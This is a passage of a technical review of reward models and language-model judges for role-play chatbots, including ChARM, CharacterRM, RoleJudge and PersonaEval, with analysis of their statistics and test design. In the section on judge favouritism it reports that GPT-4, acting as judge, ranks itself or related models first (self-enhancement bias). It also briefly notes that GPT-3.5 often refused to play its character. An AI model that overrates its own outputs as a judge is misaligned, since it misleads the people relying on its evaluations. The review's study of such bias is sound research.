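Even so, in Fang and colleagues' first set of experiments, the model with the margin and the language-modelling term did much better than the Bradley-Terry model. Without self-evolution, it was right on 68.6% of knowledge pairs and 66.4% of attractiveness pairs, compared with 56.5% and 55.1% for the Bradley-Terry model. If the Bradley-Terry model also lacked the language-modelling term, as it normally would, some of the difference could come from the extra training in writing dialogue. Testing a model with that term but no margin would show how much each contributes.

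Fang and colleagues also tried the margin on general data. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Skywork's 80,000 pairs and tested them on two benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

| Training method | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 87.4% | 66.8% |
| Margins written by GPT-4o | 88.2% | 66.2% |
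| Margins from the model itself | 90.5% | 68.1% |

The model's own margins worked better than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. Most of the improvement on RewardBench was in reasoning, which rose from 88.0% to 94.8%, while ordinary chat rose only from 88.3% to 88.9%. On JudgeBench, maths fell from 85.7% to 75.0% while the other three categories rose. The margin can therefore help outside role-play, but its effect varies a lot between kinds of question.

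### When the model is confidently wrong

In a pair where raters preferred the cup to the helpline answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might assign the helpline answer a much higher probability, with an $M$ of -1.5, and also score it 0.5 higher. The model began as an assistant, and "I'm so sorry to hear that" is the sort of thing assistants write. In plain Bradley-Terry training, the loss on this pair would be 0.97 and the push 0.62. With the margin, the loss is 0.31 and the push 0.27, so the model learns less than half as much from a pair it gets badly wrong.

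The margin limits the damage when raters make a mistake, since a careless click or a misread profile often produces a label to which the model assigns a very low probability. But the margin is calculated the same way when an improbable label is right, and the model has the most to learn from those pairs. The problem is worse for good writing, because a memorable line is often one that few people would have predicted. A margin based on probability therefore gives more weight to wins by predictable replies than to wins by surprising ones, which seems the wrong way round, particularly for attractiveness.

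Other researchers have chosen the opposite rule. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026), which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs, also adapts the margin to each pair, but it strengthens learning on pairs that the model has in the wrong order and weakens it on pairs that are already right. *APLOT* (2025) uses margins to focus a reward model on harder pairs, judging difficulty by how similar the two replies are in meaning and how far apart the model scores them. Both papers report better results than earlier methods, but the methods are general and the results don't show how they would perform on role-play data.

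Which rule is better depends on why the model and the label disagree. If most of the disagreements are labelling errors, learning less from them makes sense, and role-play labels are probably noisier than labels for arithmetic. If the labels were produced carefully, as in RoleRM's filtered data, learning less from them wastes the raters' work. Researchers could check by showing new raters a few hundred pairs with a strongly negative $M$. If the new raters confirmed 90% of the labels, ChARM's margin would mostly be making the model learn less from correct labels.

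### Self-evolution

ChARM's second component adds training data without new human labels. Fang and colleagues first train a seed model on human-labelled pairs, then use it to sort a pool of 20,000 unlabelled ones. Each pair in the pool already has a provisional winner, although they don't explain how they picked it. The seed model scores both replies, which gives a gap $G$, and the program adds the margin:

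$$Q = G + M$$

In the training loss $M$ counts against the gap, but here the two add up, since both are signs that the model agrees with the provisional winner. Two thresholds then divide the pool:

- Above the high threshold, the pair goes straight into the training set.
- Between the thresholds, the pair waits for a later round.
- At or below the low threshold, a program replaces the losing reply with a worse one, and the new pair goes into the training set.

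With invented thresholds of 1.0 and 0, a pair with a gap of 1.2 and an $M$ of 0.3 has a $Q$ of 1.5 and is accepted immediately. A pair with a gap of 0.4 and an $M$ of -0.3 has a $Q$ of 0.1 and is deferred. If the cup and helpline answers were in the pool, with the cup answer as provisional winner, their $Q$ would be -2.0 and the helpline answer would be replaced.

Fang and colleagues produce worse replies in three ways, which they illustrate with the robot cat Doraemon. His friend Nobita has an exam and wants a gadget called memory bread. In the preferred reply, Doraemon gives in, warns Nobita not to eat too much and rummages helplessly in his pouch. In the rejected reply, he refuses, scolds Nobita for never studying and stomps angrily.

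- Fine-grained rewriting: a strong language model makes the rejected reply less fluent and engaging. The scolding becomes "I'm not helping you this time."
- Profile replacement: a model answers as somebody else. Nobita's classmate Shizuka tells him that she isn't Doraemon and suspects him of planning to cheat.
- Expression and action removal: only the stomping goes.

These changes make the provisional label much more likely to be right, because almost anyone would choose the real Doraemon over Shizuka. They also make the comparison easier. Judging the original pair meant deciding whether an indulgent Doraemon is more appealing than a strict one, which is a question of taste, while the new pairs can be decided from a name, the length of the reply or a missing bracket. A model trained on many losing replies without actions may learn to score bracketed actions as attractive whatever they contain.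 The same shortcut might explain some of CharacterRM's high correlations.

Adding confident pairs mostly reinforces what the model learned from the seed data, including its mistakes, because the model already predicts their labels. Any new information in these pairs comes from new characters and scenes.

### Results by round

Fang and colleagues ran four rounds of self-evolution from a small seed set and four from a larger one, retraining the model each round. The table shows accuracy on characters not in the training data, with the number of training pairs in brackets.

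| Round | Knowledge, small seed | Attractiveness, small seed | Knowledge, large seed | Attractiveness, large seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.2% (2,250) | 57.4% (2,250) | 63.4% (4,800) | 59.2% (4,800) |
| 1 | 61.2% (3,176) | 58.6% (3,505) | 64.4% (6,375) | 61.4% (6,918) |
| 2 | 61.6% (3,722) | 60.8% (4,181) | 63.6% (7,084) | 62.6% (7,652) |
| 3 | 61.4% (4,225) | 61.6% (4,627) | 63.4% (7,738) | 61.0% (8,149) |
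| 4 | 62.8% (4,535) | 61.4% (4,904) | 63.8% (8,030) | 58.8% (8,328) |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the small seed set. After four rounds of self-evolution, the average accuracy of the model trained on it rose from 58.8% to 62.1% across the two qualities. By then it had roughly as many training pairs as the large seed set, but about half of them had needed no human labelling. It was at least as accurate as the model trained only on the large set's human labels, which averaged 61.3%. This makes the method useful to a team that can collect only about 2,000 labels.

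Results were less encouraging with the large seed set, where accuracy on attractiveness rose from 59.2% to 62.6% in two rounds and then fell to 58.8%, slightly below where it started. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to noisy pairs. Noise may not be the only cause, because accuracy fell by 2.2 points in the fourth round, which added just 179 pairs, about 2% of the training set. Some of the movement is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

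The test is also fairly small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 pairs per quality, the number that would result if the 1,000 pairs with unseen characters were split equally between the two qualities. A fall from 62.6% to 58.8% would then mean 19 fewer correct answers. An accuracy of about 60% on 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, although comparisons between rounds are somewhat more precise because they use the same pairs.

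### Choosing the best round on the test

In their main results, Fang and colleagues report that the complete ChARM reached accuracies of 64.4% for knowledge and 62.6% for attractiveness on unseen characters. These are the highest figures in the two large-seed columns, from round 1 for knowledge and round 2 for attractiveness. The main results without self-evolution, 63.4% and 59.2%, are the same as the seed models' accuracies. The main results and the columns evidently come from the same test, and the researchers seem to have reported whichever round did best on it.

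Reporting the best of four rounds makes self-evolution look better than it is. If retraining randomly shifts the model's accuracy up or down by about 1 point, the best of four rounds will be about 1 point too high on average, even if self-evolution does nothing. The reported gains over the seed models are 1.0 point for knowledge and 3.4 points for attractiveness. Averaged over all four rounds, the gains are 0.4 and about 1.8 points. After the fourth round, accuracy was 0.4 points higher than the seed model's for knowledge and 0.4 points lower for attractiveness.

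The usual solution is to choose the round on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. Fang and colleagues would have needed a few hundred labels to do this. The problem affects their claims about self-evolution much more than those about the margin, because self-evolution accounts for little of ChARM's total improvement.

### From 13% to 4.85%

The first version of *Act-Adaptive Margin*, from May 2025, reports a total improvement of 13% over the Bradley-Terry model. The revised version (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, reports improvements of 4.85% for role-play and 2.95% for general tasks. Its abstract doesn't explain the lower role-play figure, but the numbers in the first version rule out some explanations.

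A change of units would not explain the gap between 13% and 4.85%. The 13% is an average of two differences in percentage points, 12.9 for knowledge (from 56.5% to 69.4%) and 13.1 for attractiveness (from 55.1% to 68.2%). As a relative increase, the average would be about 23%, which is even further from 4.85%.

Self-evolution doesn't explain the drop either. The new title is only about the margin, and the abstract no longer mentions self-evolution, but the first version's improvement was still 11.7 points without self-evolution, compared with 13.0 with it.

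A stronger baseline is a more plausible explanation for ChARM's smaller lead. In the first version, the Bradley-Terry model did little better than guessing on unseen characters, which is poor for a model trained on thousands of labelled pairs. Without self-evolution, ChARM averaged 67.5% accuracy across the two qualities, while the baseline averaged 55.8%. If better training had raised the baseline to about 62.7%, the same ChARM would have led by only 4.85 points.

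The experiments also changed. The revised abstract describes two versions of the margin, where the first paper had one. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* submitted with the revised paper, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that they used GPT-4o to generate synthetic narrative data and recruited annotators through crowdsourcing. The first version attributes its labels to experts. If these are the same people, the original labels may be less reliable than "expert" suggests; if not, the new figure partly reflects new data.

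The general results suggest that the difference comes from the role-play experiments. In the first version, the margin added 3.1 points on RewardBench and 1.3 on JudgeBench, an average of 2.2, which is similar to the revised figure of 2.95%, whereas the role-play figure fell by more than half. For anyone deciding whether to add the margin to their own reward model, about 5% is the more sensible expectation, because that estimate is later and doesn't include self-evolution.

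## Trained scorers compared with general language models as judges

Training a scorer takes thousands of human judgements. A team can avoid that work by instructing a general language model to judge the replies, so a trained scorer is worth building only if it has some advantage over the general model. It might agree better with people, cost less per reply, be easier to inspect or stay available for longer. The choice of judge also affects which chatbot ranks highest.

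### Two rankings of the same chatbots

Tu and colleagues scored the 15 chatbots in CharacterEval with both CharacterRM and GPT-4, which was given two worked examples. The table shows the average attractiveness scores of nine of the chatbots and their ranks among all 15.

| Chatbot | Developer | CharacterRM's score | Rank | GPT-4's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-NPC-Turbo | Baichuan | 2.946 | 1 | 3.633 | 11 |
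| InternLM-20B | SenseTime and Shanghai AI Lab | 2.911 | 2 | 3.807 | 4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | 2.902 | 3 | 3.777 | 6 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | 2.890 | 4 | 3.800 | 5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Baichuan | 2.874 | 5 | 3.739 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.873 | 6 | 4.108 | 1 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 2.858 | 7 | 3.847 | 3 |
| XVERSE-13B | XVERSE | 2.830 | 8 | 3.941 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2.293 | 15 | 3.230 | 15 |

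CharacterRM ranks BC-NPC-Turbo as the most attractive chatbot, while GPT-4, used as a judge, ranks itself first. The ranks exaggerate the disagreement a little, because CharacterRM's top six are within 0.073 points of each other. GPT-4 leads its own ranking by 0.167 points, more than twice that spread.

Across all 15 chatbots, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation (Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores) of 0.55. Without BC-NPC-Turbo and GPT-4, it rises to 0.75, so those two account for much of the disagreement. They also have the most obvious connection to a judge, since CharacterRM started from a Baichuan model.

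Both judges, CharacterRM and GPT-4, give GPT-4 the highest score for communication skills, but they differ sharply on human-likeness. CharacterRM ranks BC-NPC-Turbo first and GPT-4 twelfth, while GPT-4 ranks itself first and BC-NPC-Turbo tenth.

In a second example, He and colleagues scored seven chatbots with their own reward model, with ChatGPT and with three general dialogue evaluators called PairEval, G-Eval and GPTScore. Their chatbot, Crab, came first only with their reward model. ChatGPT ranked the role-playing model Haruhi-Zero-7B first, G-Eval ranked GPT-4o first, and PairEval and GPTScore ranked GPT-4 first. The reward model ranked GPT-3.5 last, while G-Eval ranked it second. He and colleagues had also used their reward model to refine Crab's training, which could have given Crab an advantage. But people who compared Crab's replies with those of GPT-3.5 and Pygmalion-2-7B ranked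 Crab's first about 48% of the time, above the 33% expected by chance.

### Do judges favour their relatives?

A judge shows favouritism if, compared with people's ratings, it overrates a related chatbot more than it overrates other chatbots. Tu and colleagues include GPT-4's scores only for reference and acknowledge its "self-enhancement bias", a model's tendency to overrate its own text. The judge in their experiment was a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and the chatbot was another version of GPT-4, so the judge was scoring a closely related model rather than itself.

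The two rankings can't show which judge is biased. Suppose judge $j$ gives chatbot $c$ an average score of

$$s_{jc} = a_j + q_c + b_{jc}$$

where $a_j$ is how generous the judge is overall, $q_c$ is how good people think the chatbot is, and $b_{jc}$ is any extra credit this judge gives this chatbot. CharacterRM scores BC-NPC-Turbo 0.073 above GPT-4, and GPT-4 scores it 0.475 below. The difference between those gaps is

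$$(2.946 - 2.873) - (3.633 - 4.108) = 0.548$$

Generosity and quality cancel out, so all of the 0.548 comes from the extra credit, which either judge or both could be giving. The figure also includes the effect of any other way a judge differs from people, such as giving less weight to bracketed actions. The calculation assumes that both judges spread their scores equally widely across the five-point scale.

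Other scores are evidence that GPT-4 does not always favour GPT models as a judge. It ranks GPT-3.5 last for attractiveness, as CharacterRM does, and scores Baichuan2-13B above GPT-4 for conversational ability (4.734 against 4.712). However, even a judge biased towards GPT models might rank GPT-3.5 last, because that model often refused to play the character.

The evidence that CharacterRM favours Baichuan models is also mixed. It puts all three Baichuan chatbots in the top five for attractiveness, but it was trained on human ratings, and the raters may have liked those chatbots. Its scores also agree with human ratings more closely than GPT-4's do on human-likeness and expression diversity, where it gives BC-NPC-Turbo its highest ranks. Its Baichuan base model could still introduce bias. For instance, if raters liked fluent replies, CharacterRM might have learned to reward resemblance to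 Baichuan's own writing as a rough sign of fluency.

The best evidence would be human ratings of the same replies, averaged for each chatbot. If people also rated BC-NPC-Turbo 0.07 points above GPT-4, nearly all of the 0.548-point difference would come from GPT-4 as judge. If they rated GPT-4 0.2 points higher, about half would come from each judge. Researchers could also retrain CharacterRM on the same ratings from a different base model, such as Qwen. If the Baichuan chatbots then fell in the ranking, the base model would be the likely cause.

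In *CharacterBox*, Wang and colleagues tried to keep their judge from favoring its own outputs by building it on ChatGLM3-6B, which wasn't one of the nine models they were comparing. But they trained it to reproduce GPT-4's scores, and GPT-4 gave itself the highest average scores in both languages, so the choice of base model didn't remove any bias already in the training scores.

### Telling who is speaking

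*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from CharacterBench's) questions whether general language models understand characters well enough to judge them. It argues that a judge should at least be able to identify who is speaking, a test that has the advantage of a correct answer.

In each example, the model reads a line from a named character and a reply from an unknown one. It then divides its confidence among four possible speakers, each described in a detailed profile. The wrong options are usually characters whose profiles closely resemble the right one. Most of the dialogue comes from English novels, with smaller sets from Chinese scripts and from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert.

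Most models were right 40% to 60% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 68.8%. Twenty students, who answered 50 questions each, averaged 90.8%. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and an unknown speaker replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker, because the cautious tone suited her, and gave Ron, the correct answer, 10%.

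Gemini's 68.8% and the students' score come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between models and people. The researchers cut more than 110,000 examples to 28,565 by removing those that were too short or that the model Qwen-max found easy. They then drew the students' questions from the ones that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered wrongly with high confidence. The students' result is impressive because a strong model had failed these questions. Because the researchers removed easy examples, Gemini's 68.8% doesn't show how well it would identify speakers in ordinary dialogue.

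A judge of role-play normally knows who is speaking, because the prompt includes the character's name and profile. PersonaEval, which tests whether a model can identify the speaker, is therefore most relevant to judging fidelity to a character. Deciding whether a line came from Ron or Hermione is similar to deciding whether it suits Ron, but has little to do with whether the line is attractive or kind.

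Among the prompted judges in these experiments, models trained to reason at length did best. Showing a model a few solved examples helped, although the benefit levelled off by five, and taking a vote over several attempts made almost no difference. Two versions of Doubao that ByteDance had fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the general versions. This is evidence against the idea behind ChARM's margin, that a model able to play a character can also judge one. The Doubao experiment didn't test training on human ratings, so it isn't evidence against that method.

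### What training on ratings adds

He and colleagues' reward model allows a direct comparison, because ChatGPT scored the same dialogues on the same six qualities. The dataset has 6,000 dialogues with 171 characters. Two annotators scored each item, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers used 80% of the data to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write out the scores, and kept the rest for testing. They report these Spearman correlations with the human scores:

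| Quality | Trained model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Role knowledge | 0.533 | 0.165 |
| Emotional expression | 0.494 | 0.066 |
| Interactive engagement | 0.142 | 0.114 |

Training helped a great deal with knowledge and emotion but hardly at all with engagement, the quality closest to attractiveness. Perhaps neither model picked up what the raters found engaging, or the raters didn't agree on it. Agreement between annotators was 83% on the F1 measure, but that figure covers all the qualities together. After a trial round, He and colleagues dropped empathy as a separate quality because annotators' scores for it varied widely and few dialogues gave the character a chance to show it.

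The comparison may make the trained model look better than it is. To get a wide range of scores, the researchers had ChatGPT write deliberately poor dialogues, which made up 30% of the data. The trained model could learn to recognise these, while ChatGPT had to judge its own writing. But ChatGPT also made some obvious mistakes, such as giving the reply "I have not yet made up my mind" full marks for emotional expression, engagement and two other qualities.

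The judge in *CharacterBox*, which was trained on GPT-4's scores, agreed with experts better than GPT-4 did on four of the seven qualities, but not overall. Its correlation with the experts' scores was higher than GPT-4's for knowledge accuracy (0.681 against 0.445) and lower for emotional expression (0.464 against 0.597). The judge may do better on some qualities because GPT-4's scores vary somewhat at random, and a model trained on many of them learns the average. Training raised the base model's overall correlation from 0.482 to 0.610.

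The information given to a judge may matter as much as its training. CharacterJudge, which was trained on the human scores in CharacterBench, was much worse at judging empathy when its input left out the relevant passage and the feeling it expressed. Adding the same information to a general language model's prompt would be much cheaper than collecting ratings.

### Judges that write out their reasons

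A generative reward model combines the two approaches. It is trained to judge, like a scorer, but it writes an explanation before its verdict, as a prompted judge can. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HER*, trained one for role-play called HER-RM, and Hugging Face's *HER-RM* page offers a 32-billion-parameter version for download. HER-RM writes criteria for each case and then compares two replies.

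For Mara's storm, such a judge might write that a good reply should address the missed ferry, offer practical help and stay curt. Reply A, with the second cup and the six o'clock boat, would then beat reply C, which only remarks that ferries leave. For Count Varga, the criteria might require him to notice his victim's shame and exploit it. This resembles RoleplayEval's method, but nobody has to write the criteria by hand, so it could work for characters that users invent.

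A judge that writes its own criteria may choose the wrong ones. If its criteria for Mara called for warm sympathy, the helpline answer would win, and the explanation would look reasonable. People should therefore check the criteria as well as the verdicts. Du and colleagues emphasise how much their chatbots improved after training, which is only indirect evidence that the judge's verdicts match people's.

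Comparing two replies at a time also has practical drawbacks. Ranking eight replies takes up to 28 comparisons, while a scorer needs only eight scores. The results can form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge may favour whichever reply comes first, so it's safer to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

### A judge for spoken role-play

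In *Character Beyond Speech*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built RoleJudge, a judge for characters who talk aloud. It writes out its reasoning, then scores a single reply instead of comparing two. The dataset contains 14,032 samples from 50 characters. For the training set, Gemini 3 Pro described how each voice sounded, GPT-4.1 turned the descriptions into reasons and scores, and volunteers checked the results. People scored the test set, 10% of the data, from scratch.

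RoleJudge started from Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model that accepts sound as well as text. After some ordinary training on the reasons and scores, it went through reinforcement learning. For each sample it wrote several evaluations, and each one earned a reward based on how close its score $s$ was to the label $s_c$:

$$r = 10\exp\left(-\frac{(s_c - s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, an exact match earns 10, an error of one point earns about 6.1, and an error of two points about 1.4.

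The training method normally compares each evaluation's reward with the average for its group, so it reinforces the least bad evaluation even when all of them are bad. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues first had the model evaluate known good examples, such as the actor's original line. If it judged those badly, it learned less from the rest of the group. Accuracy was 69.1% with ordinary training alone. Standard reinforcement learning raised it to 82.7%, and adding the known examples raised it to 86.0%.

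Accuracy here is the share of scores that exactly match the human score. The table compares accuracy with Pearson correlation for the two qualities that depend most on the voice.

| Judge | Emotion, exact matches | Emotion, correlation | Vocal style, exact matches | Vocal style, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleJudge | 85.1% | 0.81 | 75.9% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.8% | 0.68 | 51.6% | 0.59 |
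| GPT-4o-audio | 61.2% | 0.51 | 52.4% | 0.46 |

For vocal style, RoleJudge beats Gemini 3 Pro by 24 percentage points on exact matches with human ratings but by only 0.03 on correlation. The two are therefore about equally good at telling better voices from worse ones, and RoleJudge is mainly better at matching the raters' scale. A prompted judge that always scored one point too high would have no exact matches but a perfect correlation, and subtracting one point from each score would correct it. For emotion, RoleJudge leads on both measures, so training seems to have improved its ranking of performances as well as its match to the scale.

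Training greatly improved scoring of the qualities that depend only on the words, but RoleJudge still didn't outperform a prompted judge. On logical coherence, Qwen2-Audio matched the human score 40.9% of the time, RoleJudge 94.8%, and GPT-4.1, working from transcripts, 96.6%. Ten volunteers also compared the judges' evaluations of 100 conversations and preferred RoleJudge's to Gemini 3 Pro's in 79.

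Evidence from other work on speech is mixed. *Speech-DRAME* (2025) found that a judge fine-tuned on human ratings clearly outperformed prompted audio models. But *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. If people often disagree about vocal style, a correlation of 0.6 may leave little room for improvement.

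Gemini 3 Pro is the newest general model in any of these comparisons, and Fu and colleagues posted their results in April 2026. Most of the other studies used versions of GPT-4 or ChatGPT that are now years old. A trained scorer's lead over one of those models is weak evidence that it would beat a current one.

### Which judge is which

Some of these judges share a name, so "CharacterRM scores" or "RoleRM scores" in a paper could come from either of two unrelated models. The correlations in the table come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the judges.

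| Judge | Starting model | Source of training labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterRM (CharacterEval) | Baichuan2-13B | Human ratings of replies | 0.385 for empathy |
| CharacterRM (*CharacterBox*) | ChatGLM3-6B | GPT-4's scores in 100 scenes | 0.610 overall |
| RoleRM (*Crab*) | Llama-3-8B | Human ratings of dialogues | 0.494 for emotional expression |
| RoleRM (RoleRMBench) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mainly human rankings of five replies | Measured by pairwise accuracy instead |
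| CharacterJudge (CharacterBench) | Not listed | Human ratings of replies | 0.65 for empathy in Chinese |
| RoleJudge (speech) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | GPT-4.1's scores, checked by people | 0.81 for emotion |

### Cost, inspection and stability

A scorer costs a lot to create and little to run, while a prompted judge is the reverse. If labels and training cost $F$, a prompted judgement costs $p$ and a scorer's judgement costs $q$, the scorer becomes cheaper after

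$$N = \frac{F}{p - q}$$

judgements. Suppose $F$ is $20,000, $p$ is 1 cent and $q$ is a tenth of a cent. The scorer then pays for itself after about 2.2 million judgements. Scoring 15 chatbots on CharacterEval takes about 274,000 if each example has four metrics, so a team would have to repeat the whole comparison eight times. A team that only wants to compare chatbots now and then would do better with a prompted judge, preferably from a developer that made none of the chatbots. Training a chatbot can use up millions of judgements much faster. A generative reward model costs more per judgement than an ordinary scorer of the same size, because it has to write its reasons.

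Written reasons make some mistakes easy to catch. When ChatGPT praises the emotional expression in "I have not yet made up my mind", a reader can see that something is wrong. A score of 3 from an ordinary scorer wouldn't reveal such a mistake. But a plausible explanation may not be the real basis for the verdict. One test is to change a criterion and let the judge continue from there. If the changed criterion says that Mara should refuse to help and the judge still chooses the reply with the cup, its criteria probably aren't determining its choice.

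A judge's stability depends more on who controls the model than on whether it was specially trained. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4 that scored CharacterEval, but a general model that a team has downloaded is as permanent as CharacterRM, provided the team also keeps the prompt and settings the same.

A judge can go out of date even if it never changes. CharacterRM learned from ratings of chatbots from 2023 or early 2024, and readers may since have grown tired of phrases that seemed fresh then. A team could check for this each year by collecting new ratings of a few hundred recent replies and comparing the judge's scores with them. They should also keep an older set of rated replies and run each new judge on it, so that they can tell a change in the chatbots from a change in the judge. With 300 preference pairs and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage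 points, which is small enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one.

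## Testing the judge on characters it has not seen

A user can invent a character in a minute, but collecting ratings of its replies takes much longer. A service that lets users write characters like Mara therefore needs a judge that works before those ratings exist. A judge that agrees well with people on familiar characters may still fail on new ones, because a model trained on ratings can learn about particular characters as well as about quality.

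### What a judge could learn about a character

Lv Xiucai, one of CharacterEval's characters, is the well-read and rather arrogant accountant at Tong Xiangyu's inn. His profile lists "Confucius once said..." as a typical opening. If raters enjoyed replies in which he quotes Confucius, a model trained on their ratings could learn to score any such reply highly, even one that makes no sense in the scene. It could also learn facts about the inn from other scenes and use them to spot mistakes that can't be detected from his profile alone. And if raters were fond of Lv, it could learn to score his replies higher than other characters' replies.

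These habits affect ratings and pairs differently. Suppose a model's score for reply $y$ by character $c$ has three parts:

$$r(c, y) = q(y) + f(c) + g(c, y)$$

Here $q$ is general quality, $f$ is fondness for the character, and $g$ covers features that matter only for that character, such as the Confucius quotation. Both replies in a preference pair belong to the same character, so $f$ cancels out when the model compares them. ChARM and RoleRM learn from pairs, so information about which characters are popular does not help them.

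CharacterRM learns from absolute ratings, so it does gain from predicting each character's average rating. Doing so would raise its correlation with people's ratings, as predicting each metric's average would, but wouldn't help anyone choose between two of Lv's replies. The catchphrases in $g$ don't cancel, so they can mislead both kinds of model.

A judge's familiarity with a character is acceptable in itself, since fans also know the catchphrases. A studio with a fixed cast can reasonably train and test its judge on that cast, but a service with user-written characters couldn't use those results to predict how well a judge would work there.

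### How CharacterEval divides its data

CharacterEval's training and test examples involve the same 77 characters. CharacterRM trained on 6,811 examples, an average of about 88 per character.

The training and test sets share conversations as well as characters. Tu and colleagues split the data by example instead of by conversation, and their 1,785 conversations provide about six examples each. If the split was random, a test example from a six-example conversation had about a 99% chance of sharing that conversation with at least one training example. For instance, CharacterRM could have been tested on the sixth turn of a quarrel about the inn's accounts after training on the eighth, whose context includes the scriptwriter's own reply to the sixth.

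CharacterRM's correlations with human ratings were therefore measured on familiar characters in mostly familiar scenes, so they don't show how well it would judge Mara. In reply to a question about data leakage, Tu and colleagues point out that their metrics don't compare replies with a reference text, so a chatbot that has memorised the script gets no automatic credit for reciting it. That doesn't address the problem of a judge being tested on characters it was trained on.

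Splitting by conversation would at least separate the scenes. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studies chatbots that watch a film clip before they reply, similarly puts all the examples from one clip on the same side of the split. But its roughly 34,000 examples come from only 37 films, so a character can still appear on both sides in different clips, which only a split by character would prevent.

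### ChARM on seen and unseen characters

Fang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a role-play reward model on new characters. They collected human labels for 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 with new characters. The table shows the accuracy of the complete ChARM and three reduced versions. The last row is the plain Bradley-Terry model.

| Version | Knowledge, seen | Knowledge, unseen | Attractiveness, seen | Attractiveness, unseen |
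|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ChARM | 74.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% | 62.6% |
| No self-evolution | 73.8% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| No self-evolution or language-modelling term | 67.4% | 62.6% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| No self-evolution or margin | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |

On unseen characters, ChARM's accuracy is 10.0 points lower for knowledge and 11.2 points lower for attractiveness. Its advantage over guessing for attractiveness shrinks by nearly half, from 23.8 points to 12.6. The Bradley-Terry model starts with a smaller advantage, and its accuracy on unseen characters is barely better than guessing, at 52.0% for attractiveness and 50.8% for knowledge.

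ChARM is much more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on unseen characters, by 13.6 points for knowledge and 10.6 for attractiveness, and Fang and colleagues conclude that their method greatly improves generalisation. But ChARM is also more accurate on seen characters, and it doesn't depend less on familiarity. Its accuracy drops from seen to unseen characters by slightly less than the Bradley-Terry model's for knowledge (10.0 against 11.4 points) and by more for attractiveness (11.2 against 6.2).

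The reduced versions suggest which parts of ChARM help with new characters. The language-modelling term, which trains the model to write dialogue while it learns to score, adds 6.4 points for knowledge and 8.8 for attractiveness on seen characters, but only 0.8 and 1.0 on unseen ones. This may be because the model is mainly learning to write like the characters in its training data. The margin, which adjusts how much the model learns from each pair, seems to be more widely useful. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model was also trained without the language-modelling term, the difference between the last two rows shows that the margin adds 11.8 points for knowledge and 6.2 for attractiveness on unseen characters.

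### How certain the drop is

The figures are consistent with 500 pairs in each cell of the table. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For attractiveness, the standard error is about 2.0 points on seen characters and 2.2 on unseen ones. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.2^2}$, or about 3, so the 95% interval for the 11.2-point drop is about 5 to 17 points. The interval for the drop in knowledge is about 4 to 16 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either drop. The Bradley-Terry model's 6.2-point drop for attractiveness is less certain, with an interval of about 0 to 12 points, and its 52.0% on unseen characters is consistent with guessing.

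These intervals treat every pair as independent, which is optimistic. If a judge misunderstands Count Varga, it will probably get several of his pairs wrong. With $m$ pairs per character and a correlation of $\rho$ between results for the same character, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If the 500 unseen pairs for attractiveness involve 50 characters with ten pairs each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the variance increases by a factor of 1.9. The margin of error around 62.6% then rises from 4.2 to 5.8 percentage points.

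Even a real drop may have causes other than unfamiliar characters. The seen pairs use characters from the training set, while the unseen pairs come from part of RoleplayPref, which Fang and colleagues built with 1,108 characters. The responses in the unseen pairs might be closer in quality and so harder to rank. One way to check is to run a prompted judge on both groups, since it was trained on neither. If its accuracy also fell by 5 points, harder pairs would probably account for about 5 points of ChARM's 11-point drop. The Bradley-Terry model can't be used for this check because it was trained on the same characters as ChARM.

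"Unseen" also means only that a character was absent from the reward model's training pairs. ChARM started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had almost certainly been trained on a lot of text about famous characters. RoleplayPref covers 13 kinds of character, including film characters, athletes, scientists and custom characters. An unseen character from a famous film tests something different from a newly invented one. For a service like Mara's, accuracy on custom characters would be the most useful figure, although the test may include too few of them to measure it well.

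### RoleRMBench's design

RoleRMBench covers many more judges. Ding and colleagues drew its dialogues from the test and validation portions of four existing collections:

- CoSER, with 29,798 dialogues and 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books
- RoleMRC, with about 10,200 character profiles and instructions for the characters to follow
- CharacterBench, with 3,956 characters in Chinese and English
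- CharacterEval, with its 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts

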